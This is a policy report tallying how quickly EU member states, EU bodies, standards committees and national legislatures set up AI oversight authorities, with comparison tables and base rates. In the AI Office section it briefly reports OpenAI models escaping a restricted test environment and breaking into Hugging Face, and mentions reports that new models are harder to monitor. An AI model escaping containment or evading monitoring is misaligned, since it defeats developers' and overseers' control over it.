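Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority supervises AI products on sale or in use. For example, it can demand the documentation and training data for software that ranks job applicants, order changes to the software, and fine the company that sells it. It also takes complaints from the public. A member state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for EU institutions and the other member states.

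Some risky AI systems, such as those inside certain medical devices, need a check by an outside testing body before they go on sale. A notifying authority approves and monitors these testing bodies.

The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, rather than either of these authorities, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

States can meet this duty fairly easily on paper. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 responsibilities that the Act places on the national level, 18 of them for setting up the system of governance, and noted that a state may appoint any kind of public body. A legal text that names an existing telecoms regulator is enough. The Act also requires adequate staff, money and equipment, but the counts below show only how many states reached the stage of legal founding, which is well short of a working supervisor.

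### The count from July 2025 to July 2026

The European Commission anticipated the delays. Roberto Viola, the official in charge of digital policy, reminded all 27 governments of the deadline in a letter titled *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (25 June 2025). The covering email called it a "courtesy reminder". In an annex, the Commission asked any state whose legal act would not be ready to list the remaining steps, give an expected adoption date and mention any political factors that might change it.

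*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline, 21 member states had not yet submitted a law to implement the Act and 13 had not announced their authorities. It drew on official websites, press reports and legal blogs. Not all of the other 14 states had firm plans. Bulgaria's plan came from a minor party in parliament, and Germany's came from a draft that was written before the 2025 election and was not on any government website.

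*EU AI Act implementation* (Cullen International, September 2025) surveyed 18 states and found that only a few had designated their enforcement authorities. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026, so at least three of the nine states that the Future of Life Institute counts as finished missed the deadline. Denmark's law took effect on the deadline.

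The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Commission's public list named contact points for eight of the 27 member states. A month later, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found that only three countries (Denmark, Finland and Italy) had a national AI law in force and that nine more had proposals.

Germany is the clearest change since the June count. Its implementing law came into force on 29 July 2026 and put the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) in charge of market surveillance, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The draft that the cabinet approved in February also made the agency a notifying authority. If the final law kept that provision, Germany has both types of authority, and the count rises to ten of 27 member states, or 37 per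 cent, almost exactly a year after the deadline.

| Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | States that had announced or drafted a choice of authorities | 14 of 27 |
| March 2026 | States with a contact point on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| April 2026 | States with a national AI law, among 19 surveyed | 3 |
| 17 June 2026 | States that had designated both kinds of authority | 9 of 27 |
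| 29 July 2026 | The same, adding Germany | 10 of 27 |

The true figure for late 2026 may be higher. Poland's lower house had passed its bill on 11 June, and the bill was waiting for the upper house. The Greek government was due to publish a draft that month. Even if both countries have since finished, the total by this count would still be fewer than half of the 27 member states.

Germany also shows that a government can choose its authorities long before the law appoints them. Zenner wrote in August 2024 that Germany had decided on the Federal Network Agency for market surveillance and on the national accreditation body as notifying authority. The law came 23 months later, after an election and a change of government. The Federal Network Agency remained the main regulator, but by then the draft had made it the notifying authority too.

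None of the states that have yet to finish has renounced the duty, so this report counts them all as pending rather than cancelled. A legal duty differs from an ordinary announcement mainly because it stays in force after a delay. When a Belgian or Swedish government falls behind, the next one inherits the obligation, whereas Canada's plan for a commissioner ended when the bill failed.

### Why the trackers disagree

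Competent people have put the number of member states that have complied at three, eight, nine and 27. They disagree mostly because they counted different things.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* is the least useful list, although it is the most official. An April 2026 copy names eight contact points but marks those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision, which leaves five. Slovenia's own law had already been in force for five months. The list has blanks for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute counts as finished. A blank may mean only that a government has not yet notified the Commission or that officials have not updated the page. The list also omits notifying authorities, and a state needs at least one of those to comply.

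A country can comply with Article 70 without passing a national AI act, so a count of such acts can miss countries that comply. Hungary appointed its authorities by government decree, and Ireland did so by statutory instrument, a kind of regulation that a minister can sign.

A third approach is to sort states by how firm their plans are. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* separates authorities that a state has officially designated, those that it has named in a draft or some other formal statement, and those that it has not identified. The Future of Life Institute's middle group is broader and includes both Portugal, where a junior minister announced the main authority in September 2025, and Spain, whose agency has been open for years. Together, the middle and finished groups contain 21 of 27 states, or 78 per cent. That is an accurate count of the states that have made progress,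 but a poor measure of how many have done what the law required.

The highest figure comes from the law firm CMS, which says in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that all the states complied. CMS counts every product-safety regulator that might encounter AI in its own field, including Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. This has some basis in the Act, which relies on sector regulators for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. But those bodies existed before the Act and cover particular products, so their existence is almost no evidence that a government has chosen anyone to supervise recruitment software or enforce the ban on social scoring.

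Even the best tracker can overstate progress. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as finished because a 2025 law names three authorities. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. on 6 August, said that Denmark had still not designated national supervision and lacked a route for complaints. They may both be right, because new duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, began on 2 August 2026, and the 2025 law may not have covered them.

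The most useful measure for a base rate is whether a legal text in force names both kinds of authority, because Article 70 sets that test and readers can check it against national law.

### The lists that all 27 states completed

The Act's earlier and much easier requirement was for each government to identify the public bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, ombudsmen and data protection authorities, and publish a list of them by 2 November 2024. Article 77 gives these bodies extra powers, including the right to request the documents that companies must keep about high-risk AI systems.

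By June 2026 all 27 states had produced the required lists of bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute. The lists run from one body each in Hungary and Latvia to twenty each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. CMS counted 208 bodies in all. June 2026 was nineteen months after the deadline, so some states may have been late, but 27 of 27 is far better than nine of 27.

Austria listed 19 fundamental rights bodies and Belgium 20, but neither had appointed any market surveillance or notifying authorities. The Act required the same governments to do both, so general indifference to it can't explain the gap. Choosing a market surveillance authority may require a new law, a new budget and a decision about which ministry gets control, while listing existing bodies usually requires none of these. A regulator needs the legal power to fine companies, which only parliament can grant in most countries.

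Forecasters using the Article 77 figure need to be careful about what they count as success. Nearly all governments will probably respond eventually to a new treaty or regulation that asks them to "identify relevant bodies", but the response may be a web page that names offices whose work has not changed.

### Is it quicker to use an existing body?

Governments preferred to give the work to existing bodies. Pinto found this in the 14 plans available in July 2025, and all nine states that had finished assigning roles by June 2026 had given the main ones to existing regulators, agencies or ministers. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Finland spread the work across many regulators, including its energy and medicines authorities.

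Choosing an existing regulator did not guarantee speed, however. At least nine of the twelve partly finished states had also done so, which means that only about half of the states that chose this route had completed it. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, and it was still a draft eighteen months later. The Dutch government published its draft, which planned for ten sector regulators, in April 2026, eight months after the deadline. These states already had the offices and staff but lacked a law.

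Three countries planned something new, and their cases show why it matters whether one is asking about an institution or about a legal duty.

Spain moved first, establishing its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, in September 2023, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025). That was almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. Yet Spain was still only partly compliant in June 2026 because the bill that would name its notifying authority had not passed. Spain therefore counts as an early success if the measure is whether the announced agency was created, but not if the measure is whether the country had met its duty under Article 70 by June 2026.

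Poland chose to create a new Commission on the Development and Safety of AI. Clyde & Co reported in May 2025 that the government planned to have the proposal adopted by the middle of that year. The lower house passed the bill in June 2026, about a year behind that plan, and the commission could not exist until the rest of the legislative process was complete. The commission is best treated as pending until there is evidence that a head has been appointed.

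Ireland offers the fairest comparison between designating existing bodies and setting up a new one, because the same government took on both tasks. In 2025 it designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities through a statutory instrument, with the enterprise minister as a temporary contact point. It scheduled a new National AI Office, which would coordinate them, for 2 August 2026. There is no confirmation that the office opened on time, so it too remains pending. Ireland could count as finished in June 2026 without the office because the existing bodies were enough to satisfy the law.

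These cases suggest that countries designate authorities faster when a minister or cabinet can do it by decree, as in Ireland and Hungary. When designation needs an act of parliament, naming an existing regulator appears to lose most of its speed advantage over creating a new one, because both bills can face the same legislative delays.

Austria opened an AI Service Desk inside its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and a 2023 government plan indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority. In June 2026 the desk was giving advice and Austria still had no such authority. A preparatory unit is better evidence than a speech that an authority will be built, but the unit can exist for a long time without becoming one.

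### What happened with earlier duties

The EU's earlier law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, similarly required each member state to name a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024. Like the AI Act's authorities, most coordinators were existing telecoms or media regulators with a new task.

Many states were late here too, but the Commission reacted quickly. In April 2024, about ten weeks after the deadline, it opened infringement procedures (the legal process against a state that breaks EU law) against six countries. Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator, while Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had named one without giving it the necessary powers. The Commission sent more letters in July. In May 2025 it took Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the EU's Court of Justice. At most 22 of the 27 member states, or 81 per cent, had therefore complied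 nearly fifteen months after the deadline.

The EU's deforestation regulation also required member states to name enforcement authorities, by 30 December 2023. The Commission did not send its first warning letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland until November 2026, almost three years later, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had named authorities for every commodity except rubber. If those four were the only states still behind, 23 of 27 had complied by then.

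| Duty | Deadline | States that had complied | Time since the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| List fundamental rights bodies (AI Act) | 2 November 2024 | 27 of 27 | 19 months |
| Name deforestation authorities | 30 December 2023 | About 23 of 27 | 35 months |
| Name and empower a Digital Services Coordinator | 17 February 2024 | At most 22 of 27 | 15 months |
| Name both AI authorities (AI Act) | 2 August 2025 | About 10 of 27 | 12 months |

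The table gives only a rough ranking, because the rows cover different lengths of time and the counts come from different kinds of evidence. Still, the AI authorities seem to be taking a long time to set up, even by EU standards. This is partly because the task is larger. Member states have to create two kinds of authority and a system of fines, and almost all of them have had a dispute among ministries. Another reason may be that the Commission has put less pressure on them.

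The European Commission's web page says that it "may launch" an infringement procedure against a state that fails to designate its authorities. There is no clear sign that it has done so over the AI Act. It did act on late electricity-market rules, sending letters to 18 states in September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The same number of states were behind on the AI Act in June, which suggests that missing EU deadlines is common and not specific to AI.

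The Commission may have held back because it had itself asked to postpone a large part of the AI Act. Suing a government for lacking a supervisor would have been awkward while the Commission was arguing that many of the rules that supervisor would oversee should start later. This explanation is inferred from the timing, and the Commission has not given it as a reason.

The four cases suggest that a new EU duty of this kind is unlikely to be met on time but likely to be met eventually, so any estimate needs to specify a date. Belgium, for example, is very likely to designate an authority eventually, but the chance that it would do so by the deadline was probably well under one half, and it did not.

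### The four bodies in Brussels

The Act also provides for four bodies at EU level, and all four now exist. They were easier to establish than the national authorities because the Commission could set up or convene them without waiting for 27 parliaments.

| Body | Task | Founding act | Evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models | Commission decision, 24 January 2024 | Formal information requests, 1 September 2026 |
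| AI Board | Coordinates the member states | Articles 65 and 66 of the Act | First formal meeting on 10 September 2024; tenth on 18 November 2026 |
| Scientific Panel | Gives independent technical advice and can alert the AI Office to dangerous models | Commission regulation, 7 March 2025 | Chair and vice-chair in post by November 2026 |
| Advisory Forum | Gives the views of companies, civil society and researchers | Article 67 of the Act | Second meeting on 16 November 2026 |

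The AI Office is the only one of the four with power over companies. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

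The Commission first used the new powers within a month, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of letters. One covered the risks of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of their training material. A company that gives a misleading answer can be fined.

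*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By the seven-stage test, the AI Office has used its powers, because a formal demand for information backed by fines is one of the main powers in its founding law, though the mildest. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups called on the Commission to escalate to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

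Some of this criticism concerns the law rather than the office. When OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Capacity is also a problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). But the office is clearly operating, since it asked 30 companies for documents in its first month of full powers.

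The other three bodies are advisory, so they can be expected only to hold meetings and issue opinions. The AI Board has the longest record. At its tenth meeting, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, and the Board approved rules under which it will elect its own chair for a two-year term.

The Advisory Forum is much further behind. At its second meeting, more than two years after the Act entered into force, its members elected two co-chairs, adopted rules of procedure and discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. Under a strict reading it is not yet operational, because adopting its own rules is not an output within its remit. The Scientific Panel has leaders and a clear legal task, but there is no confirmed case of it publishing an alert about a dangerous model. It could have good reason to issue none, so whether it publishes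 methods or advice will be a better test.

The rate of four out of four doesn't transfer to the member states. The Commission created the AI Office by decision six months before the Act entered into force, so the office is more like a ministry's AI institute than Poland's commission.

### A standards committee that exists but delivers late

The AI Act depends on JTC 21, a joint committee that Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. The committee has a chair, a secretariat and many expert members, and it has produced drafts. It is therefore operational by the definition used here, although it has not produced the finished standards that others are waiting for.

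The committee's job is to turn the Act's general language into instructions that an engineer can follow. For instance, the Act requires a high-risk system to have suitable risk management, good data and effective human oversight, but it does not specify how to test a dataset or how much oversight is enough. A harmonised standard would specify these details. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, the company has to work out its own proof of compliance, which a regulator may not accept.

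The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and asked for them by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including an option to skip the final vote on some drafts. They aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The original timetable was tight. The Commission made its request a year before the Act had a final text, so the experts were drafting standards for a law that was still changing. Standards committees also work by consensus, and this one had to cover fundamental rights, for which engineers have few established methods. The 2025 date was a political deadline rather than an estimate, but it still reflects the planning fallacy. European standards usually take several years, so a forecaster who had checked this would have doubted the date from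 the start.

The delay then led the EU to postpone parts of the law itself. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products a year later. Companies argued that they could not prepare without standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start once standards and other guidance were available, with a final date after which they would apply regardless. It also cited the slow designation of national authorities. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

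It is debatable how far the missing standards caused the postponement. Companies faced a real problem without them, and the Commission's first proposal explicitly linked the delay to the standards. But many politicians and firms already wanted lighter rules because they feared that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China. According to Uuk's summary of its reporting, The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The late standards probably gave supporters of delay their strongest practical argument, and the political mood made that argument easy to accept.

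Postponing the rules can make late supervisors and standards look punctual. A supervisor that is ready in late 2027 will seem on time against the new start date, even though the Act required it in August 2025. A standard published in 2026 will arrive well before the postponed rules, but more than a year after the Commission wanted it. A fair count uses the first deadline and records the extension separately, because a forecaster hearing a new promise knows only the first date.

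## Regulators that need a new law

A body that can fine AI companies, license their models or demand their records usually needs a new law, so a minister who promises such a body depends on the legislature to deliver it. This adds a point of failure that a ministry's own institute doesn't have. The promise is also weaker than a duty under EU law, because no obligation remains if the bill runs out of time.

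The government first has to write a bill and find time for it in the legislature. The new body has to stay in the bill while legislators negotiate, and the bill has to pass before anyone can appoint a head. By late 2026, none of the bodies described below that needed a new law was clearly operational.

### How often bills pass

A bill's chance of passing depends heavily on who is behind it. In the US Congress, where any member can introduce a bill, 274 of the roughly 16,000 introduced in the 2023 and 2024 session became law, or under 2 per cent. In Britain, where the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, more than nine in ten government bills become law in a typical session. The chance of passage for a body that exists only in a bill lies between these two rates.

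Both rates need adjusting before a forecaster uses them. The American rate understates how often a bill's ideas become law, because Congress often copies parts of a failed bill into a larger one, such as the annual defence act. The British rate covers only bills that ministers introduced, so it overstates how often promised bills become law, since a government can promise a bill for years without introducing it.

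British legislators acting alone get AI oversight bodies built far less often than their government does. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a new AI Authority in a bill of November 2023, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for an election in May 2024, according to Steptoe's *The UK's AI framework still in developmental stages*. Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, but Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) called it unlikely to become law. It lapsed again when the session ended in spring 2026, because bills from individual members do not carry over to the next session.

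### Canada's commissioner

Canada's proposed AI and Data Commissioner had government backing but was never created. The post was part of Bill C-27, which combined the AI act with a rewrite of privacy law and a new data protection tribunal. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session. According to the law firm Fasken (2025), every bill that had not received royal assent was "entirely terminated". Bill C-27 was one of them.

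Bill C-27 had been before Parliament for two and a half years when Trudeau's resignation ended it. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a House of Commons committee was still going through it clause by clause. Bundling the AI act with two other contested proposals probably slowed the bill, because members had to settle those proposals before they could pass the AI act.

Opponents also had complaints about the act itself. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that many people were surprised to find it in a privacy bill, and that many thought the government had made a serious mistake by not meaningfully consulting industry or civil society beforehand. Some critics wanted a stronger regulator, and objected that the commissioner would answer to the industry minister, whose job included promoting the companies the commissioner would supervise.

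Trudeau's party, now led by Mark Carney, won the election that followed on 28 April 2025 and could have brought the AI act back, but didn't. The election is therefore a poor explanation for why the commissioner was never created. The Carney government published its AI strategy in June 2026, after months of delay. *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) describes a plan centred on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI.

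The Carney government has since promised a different regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which Bill C-36 would create. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a Montreal conference in September 2026 that Canada would have a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The bill is still pending. An earlier online harms bill, which would have created a Digital Safety Commission, lapsed on the same day as C-27.

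### Britain's promised AI bill

Britain's Labour government promised an AI law but never introduced it. The party's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Bird & Bird, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). On 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election, the government said the legislation "will place the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing" and that a consultation would follow shortly (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024).

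That autumn, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the bill would reach MPs during the current parliament, make the voluntary testing agreements with developers legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The last change would have made the institute independent of the ministry that houses it. In December, Kyle told lawmakers that the law would not make testing conditions stricter, according to Hersey's *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (2024).

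By March 2025 lawyers expected the government to delay its AI bill to stay in step with the new American administration. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reported that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which lists the government's bills for the session, contained no AI bill. Two months later Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister without a general election. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that Burnham spread responsibility for technology across government and scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme within a week. The change of leader can't explain the missing AI bill, because the King's Speech had already left it out.

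The new government has left open the option of legislating. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister said in October (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The speech also praised Britain's first factory inspectors of 1833 for enforcing laws that had achieved little without them. The accompanying statement to Parliament, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), announced no AI bill but said the government was considering changes to a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords.

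A week later ministers proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Smith objects that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine such powers. Smith also argues that regulatory friction already delays Britain's access to new models, citing research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would give powers to ministers and wouldn't create a regulator.

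Access to models is now the government's main argument against a wider law. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain might regulate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Reynolds thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator.

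A committee of MPs had reached the opposite conclusion in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models, information about incidents, or action when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of any power to stop a model's deployment.

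The ministers' fear is reasonable, because the leading developers are foreign and could release their models in Britain later or not at all. But the ministers' own record also supports the committee. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and Washington to retain the institute's access, which suggests that holding off on a law does not secure that access.

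Speed was once a good reason to open the institute before passing a law. In 2023 a government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that a law takes about a year on average, while the next models were due within six months. That reason is weaker now, more than two years after the government promised to give the institute a legal basis.

The institute already counts as built, but its new legal status is best recorded as pending because nobody has formally withdrawn the pledge. Reynolds has, however, rejected the main purpose of the bill that was supposed to include it.

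### Bills in the US Congress

American bills to create an AI regulator have mostly come from individual senators. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and thought existing agencies could do much of the regulating.

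Four bills show what followed:

- Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of May 2023 proposed a five-member commission to regulate large platforms, including their use of AI.
- Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another commission that July, with the power to license the largest platforms.
- Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department in December 2024.
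- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme for advanced models, run by the Energy Department, in September 2025.

None of these bills had become law by mid-2026. The first three lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, about two weeks after Romney's bill was introduced. The fourth bill and the one that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced in September 2026 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

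These four are well-known examples, and a complete search would add many more failures and probably no successes. Congress has made more progress on a smaller proposal, the House committee bill of June 2026, which would give a legal basis to the testing centre that the Commerce Department already runs.

### California and New York

California came close to creating a new AI body in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The original bill included a Frontier Model Division to supervise them. In August, Wiener dropped the division to win support but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have set the thresholds for coverage and approved guidance. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

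In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. He wrote little about the board. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and wanted the federal government to set the rules. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

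Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which creates no such board. Developers report serious incidents to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue those that break the law. The one new group the act provides for, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, isn't an oversight body. Wiener got a law partly by asking for less, so a forecast that California would regulate advanced AI would have been correct even though the state didn't create the board.

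In New York, by contrast, bargaining added an office. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without one. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the agreed version created an office inside the Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers and report every year. The office has passed the founding stage, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it is too early to call the office operational.

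### Brazil and South Korea

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Brazil's AI bill in May 2023. It would set up a national system of AI regulation in which the existing data protection authority coordinates the regulators of banking, health and other sectors. The bill would mostly designate existing bodies, although the system itself would be new. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

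Brazil's bill is better protected than Canada's was against running out of time. The Chamber normally shelves unfinished bills at the end of its four-year term, but its rules exempt bills that came from the Senate, as this one did. An election can therefore delay the Brazilian system without forcing its supporters to start again.

South Korea set up its AI bodies before passing a law for them. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government launched a national AI committee by decree in September 2024 and opened the AI Safety Institute that November. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, and the law gave both bodies a firmer legal basis when it took effect in January 2026. The Assembly passed the act soon after Yoon declared martial law and was impeached, a far worse political crisis than the one that ended Canada's bill eleven days later.

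The next president, Lee Jae-myung, kept the committee but renamed it. South Korea completed the sequence Britain started, setting up the office first and seeking the law afterwards. But neither Korean body is evidence that legislatures create new institutions, because both opened before the vote.

### The rate for promises and the rate for bills

The table separates bodies that a government promised from those that came from individual legislators.

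| Body | First proposed | Enacted | Funded | Operational | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promised by a government** | | | | | |
| Canada: AI and Data Commissioner | June 2022 | No | No | No | Cancelled, January 2025 |
| UK: AI institute as an independent statutory body | July 2024 | No | Existing institute only | Existing institute only | Pending, with no bill |
| New York: AI office in the financial regulator | December 2025 | Yes | Not confirmed | No | Law starts January 2027 |
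| Canada: Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | 2026 | No | No | No | Pending |
| **Proposed by legislators** | | | | | |
| UK: AI Authority | November 2023 | No | No | No | Lapsed twice |
| US: two platform commissions and a review office | 2023–2024 | No | No | No | All three lapsed, January 2025 |
| US: Energy Department testing programme | September 2025 | No | No | No | Pending in mid-2026 |
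| California: Board of Frontier Models | 2024 | Passed, then vetoed | No | No | Cancelled, September 2024 |
| Brazil: national AI regulation system | May 2023 | One chamber | No | No | Pending at the end of 2025 |

One of the four government promises has become law, a rate of 25 per cent, and none of the seven proposals from legislators has. Combining the two groups gives one in eleven, or 9 per cent, which would cut a forecaster's estimate for a government promise by almost two-thirds. Adding every similar bill in Congress would push the estimate close to zero.

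The earlier counting rule also includes a legislator's proposal once the whole legislature has passed it. That adds California's board to the four government promises and makes the rate one in five. Including South Korea's committee would raise the rate to two in six, and the committee would be the only operational body in the group.

Two of the four government promises are still pending, so the rate could rise, and New York's office could be working within months.

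### Elections, vetoes and lobbying

Six of the eleven proposals have ended, and no legislature voted any of them down. Newsom vetoed one, and the other five lapsed when a session, parliament or Congress ended before legislators had finished with them. An election was the immediate cause only for the first version of Holmes's bill. For most of these bodies, the useful warning sign was a bill still in committee with little time left.

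However, bills often run out of time because of political choices. A government that badly wants a bill can usually find time for it, and opponents who can't defeat a bill can try to slow it down. Lobbying could therefore have caused several of these failures without a hostile vote.

The clearest sign of such influence is in California, where the companies publicly opposed SB 1047 and Wiener weakened it before it passed. But Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing it and later signed a law on the same subject. In Britain, Holmes accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", while ministers say they are protecting access to models. These explanations overlap, since a government that fears losing access has reason to give the companies what they want.

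## International bodies that need other countries to agree

An international body usually needs dozens of governments to agree on a text and then win approval for it at home, whereas a national regulator needs only one legislature to pass a bill. Any government can stay out, and if a leading power does, the body may open without the country whose cooperation it needs most.

### From a speech to a working organisation

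An international organisation usually starts with a leader's speech or a summit statement. Diplomats then negotiate a founding treaty, which settles what the organisation may do, who can join and how members vote, and governments sign it. A signature shows that a government supports the treaty and intends to seek approval at home, but it usually doesn't bind the country to the treaty.

A government ratifies a treaty by formally declaring that it accepts the treaty's obligations, in many countries only after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once the number of countries specified in its text have ratified it. The members can then appoint a head, hire a secretariat (the permanent staff) and decide how much each country will pay.

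The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, shows how long international agreement can take. More than 190 countries negotiated for 19 years before adopting the text in June 2023, according to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025). The treaty opened for signature that September and entered into force on 17 January 2026, 31 months after its adoption. Although the treaty was popular, with 144 signatories by late December 2025, only 80 countries had ratified it by then, more than two years after signing opened.

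Governments have found ways around this sequence. The UN General Assembly can create a panel by vote because its members have already ratified the UN Charter. Governments can also work together without a treaty, as the network of safety institutes does, or start a partnership and borrow staff from an existing organisation. Signatories to a treaty can set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires people and buys equipment while the treaty awaits ratification. These routes are quicker, but the resulting body usually has fewer powers than a treaty in force would give it.

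### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which would not require a treaty. They compared it to the UN's climate panel and hoped the whole G7 would join, but the Trump administration held out, arguing that the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and might encourage heavy regulation.

The administration changed its mind in May 2020 and presented membership as a way to promote democratic values against China's uses of AI. The body opened as the Global Partnership on AI the next month, 18 months after the announcement. Its 15 founding members were the European Union and 14 countries, including the United States. The OECD provided the secretariat in Paris, and Canada and France each supported a centre of expertise.

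The partnership that opened differed from the panel that Canada and France had announced. The climate panel assesses the state of a science for governments, while the partnership ran working groups and practical projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. It published reports and held annual summits, so it was operational, but it never had power over companies or governments.

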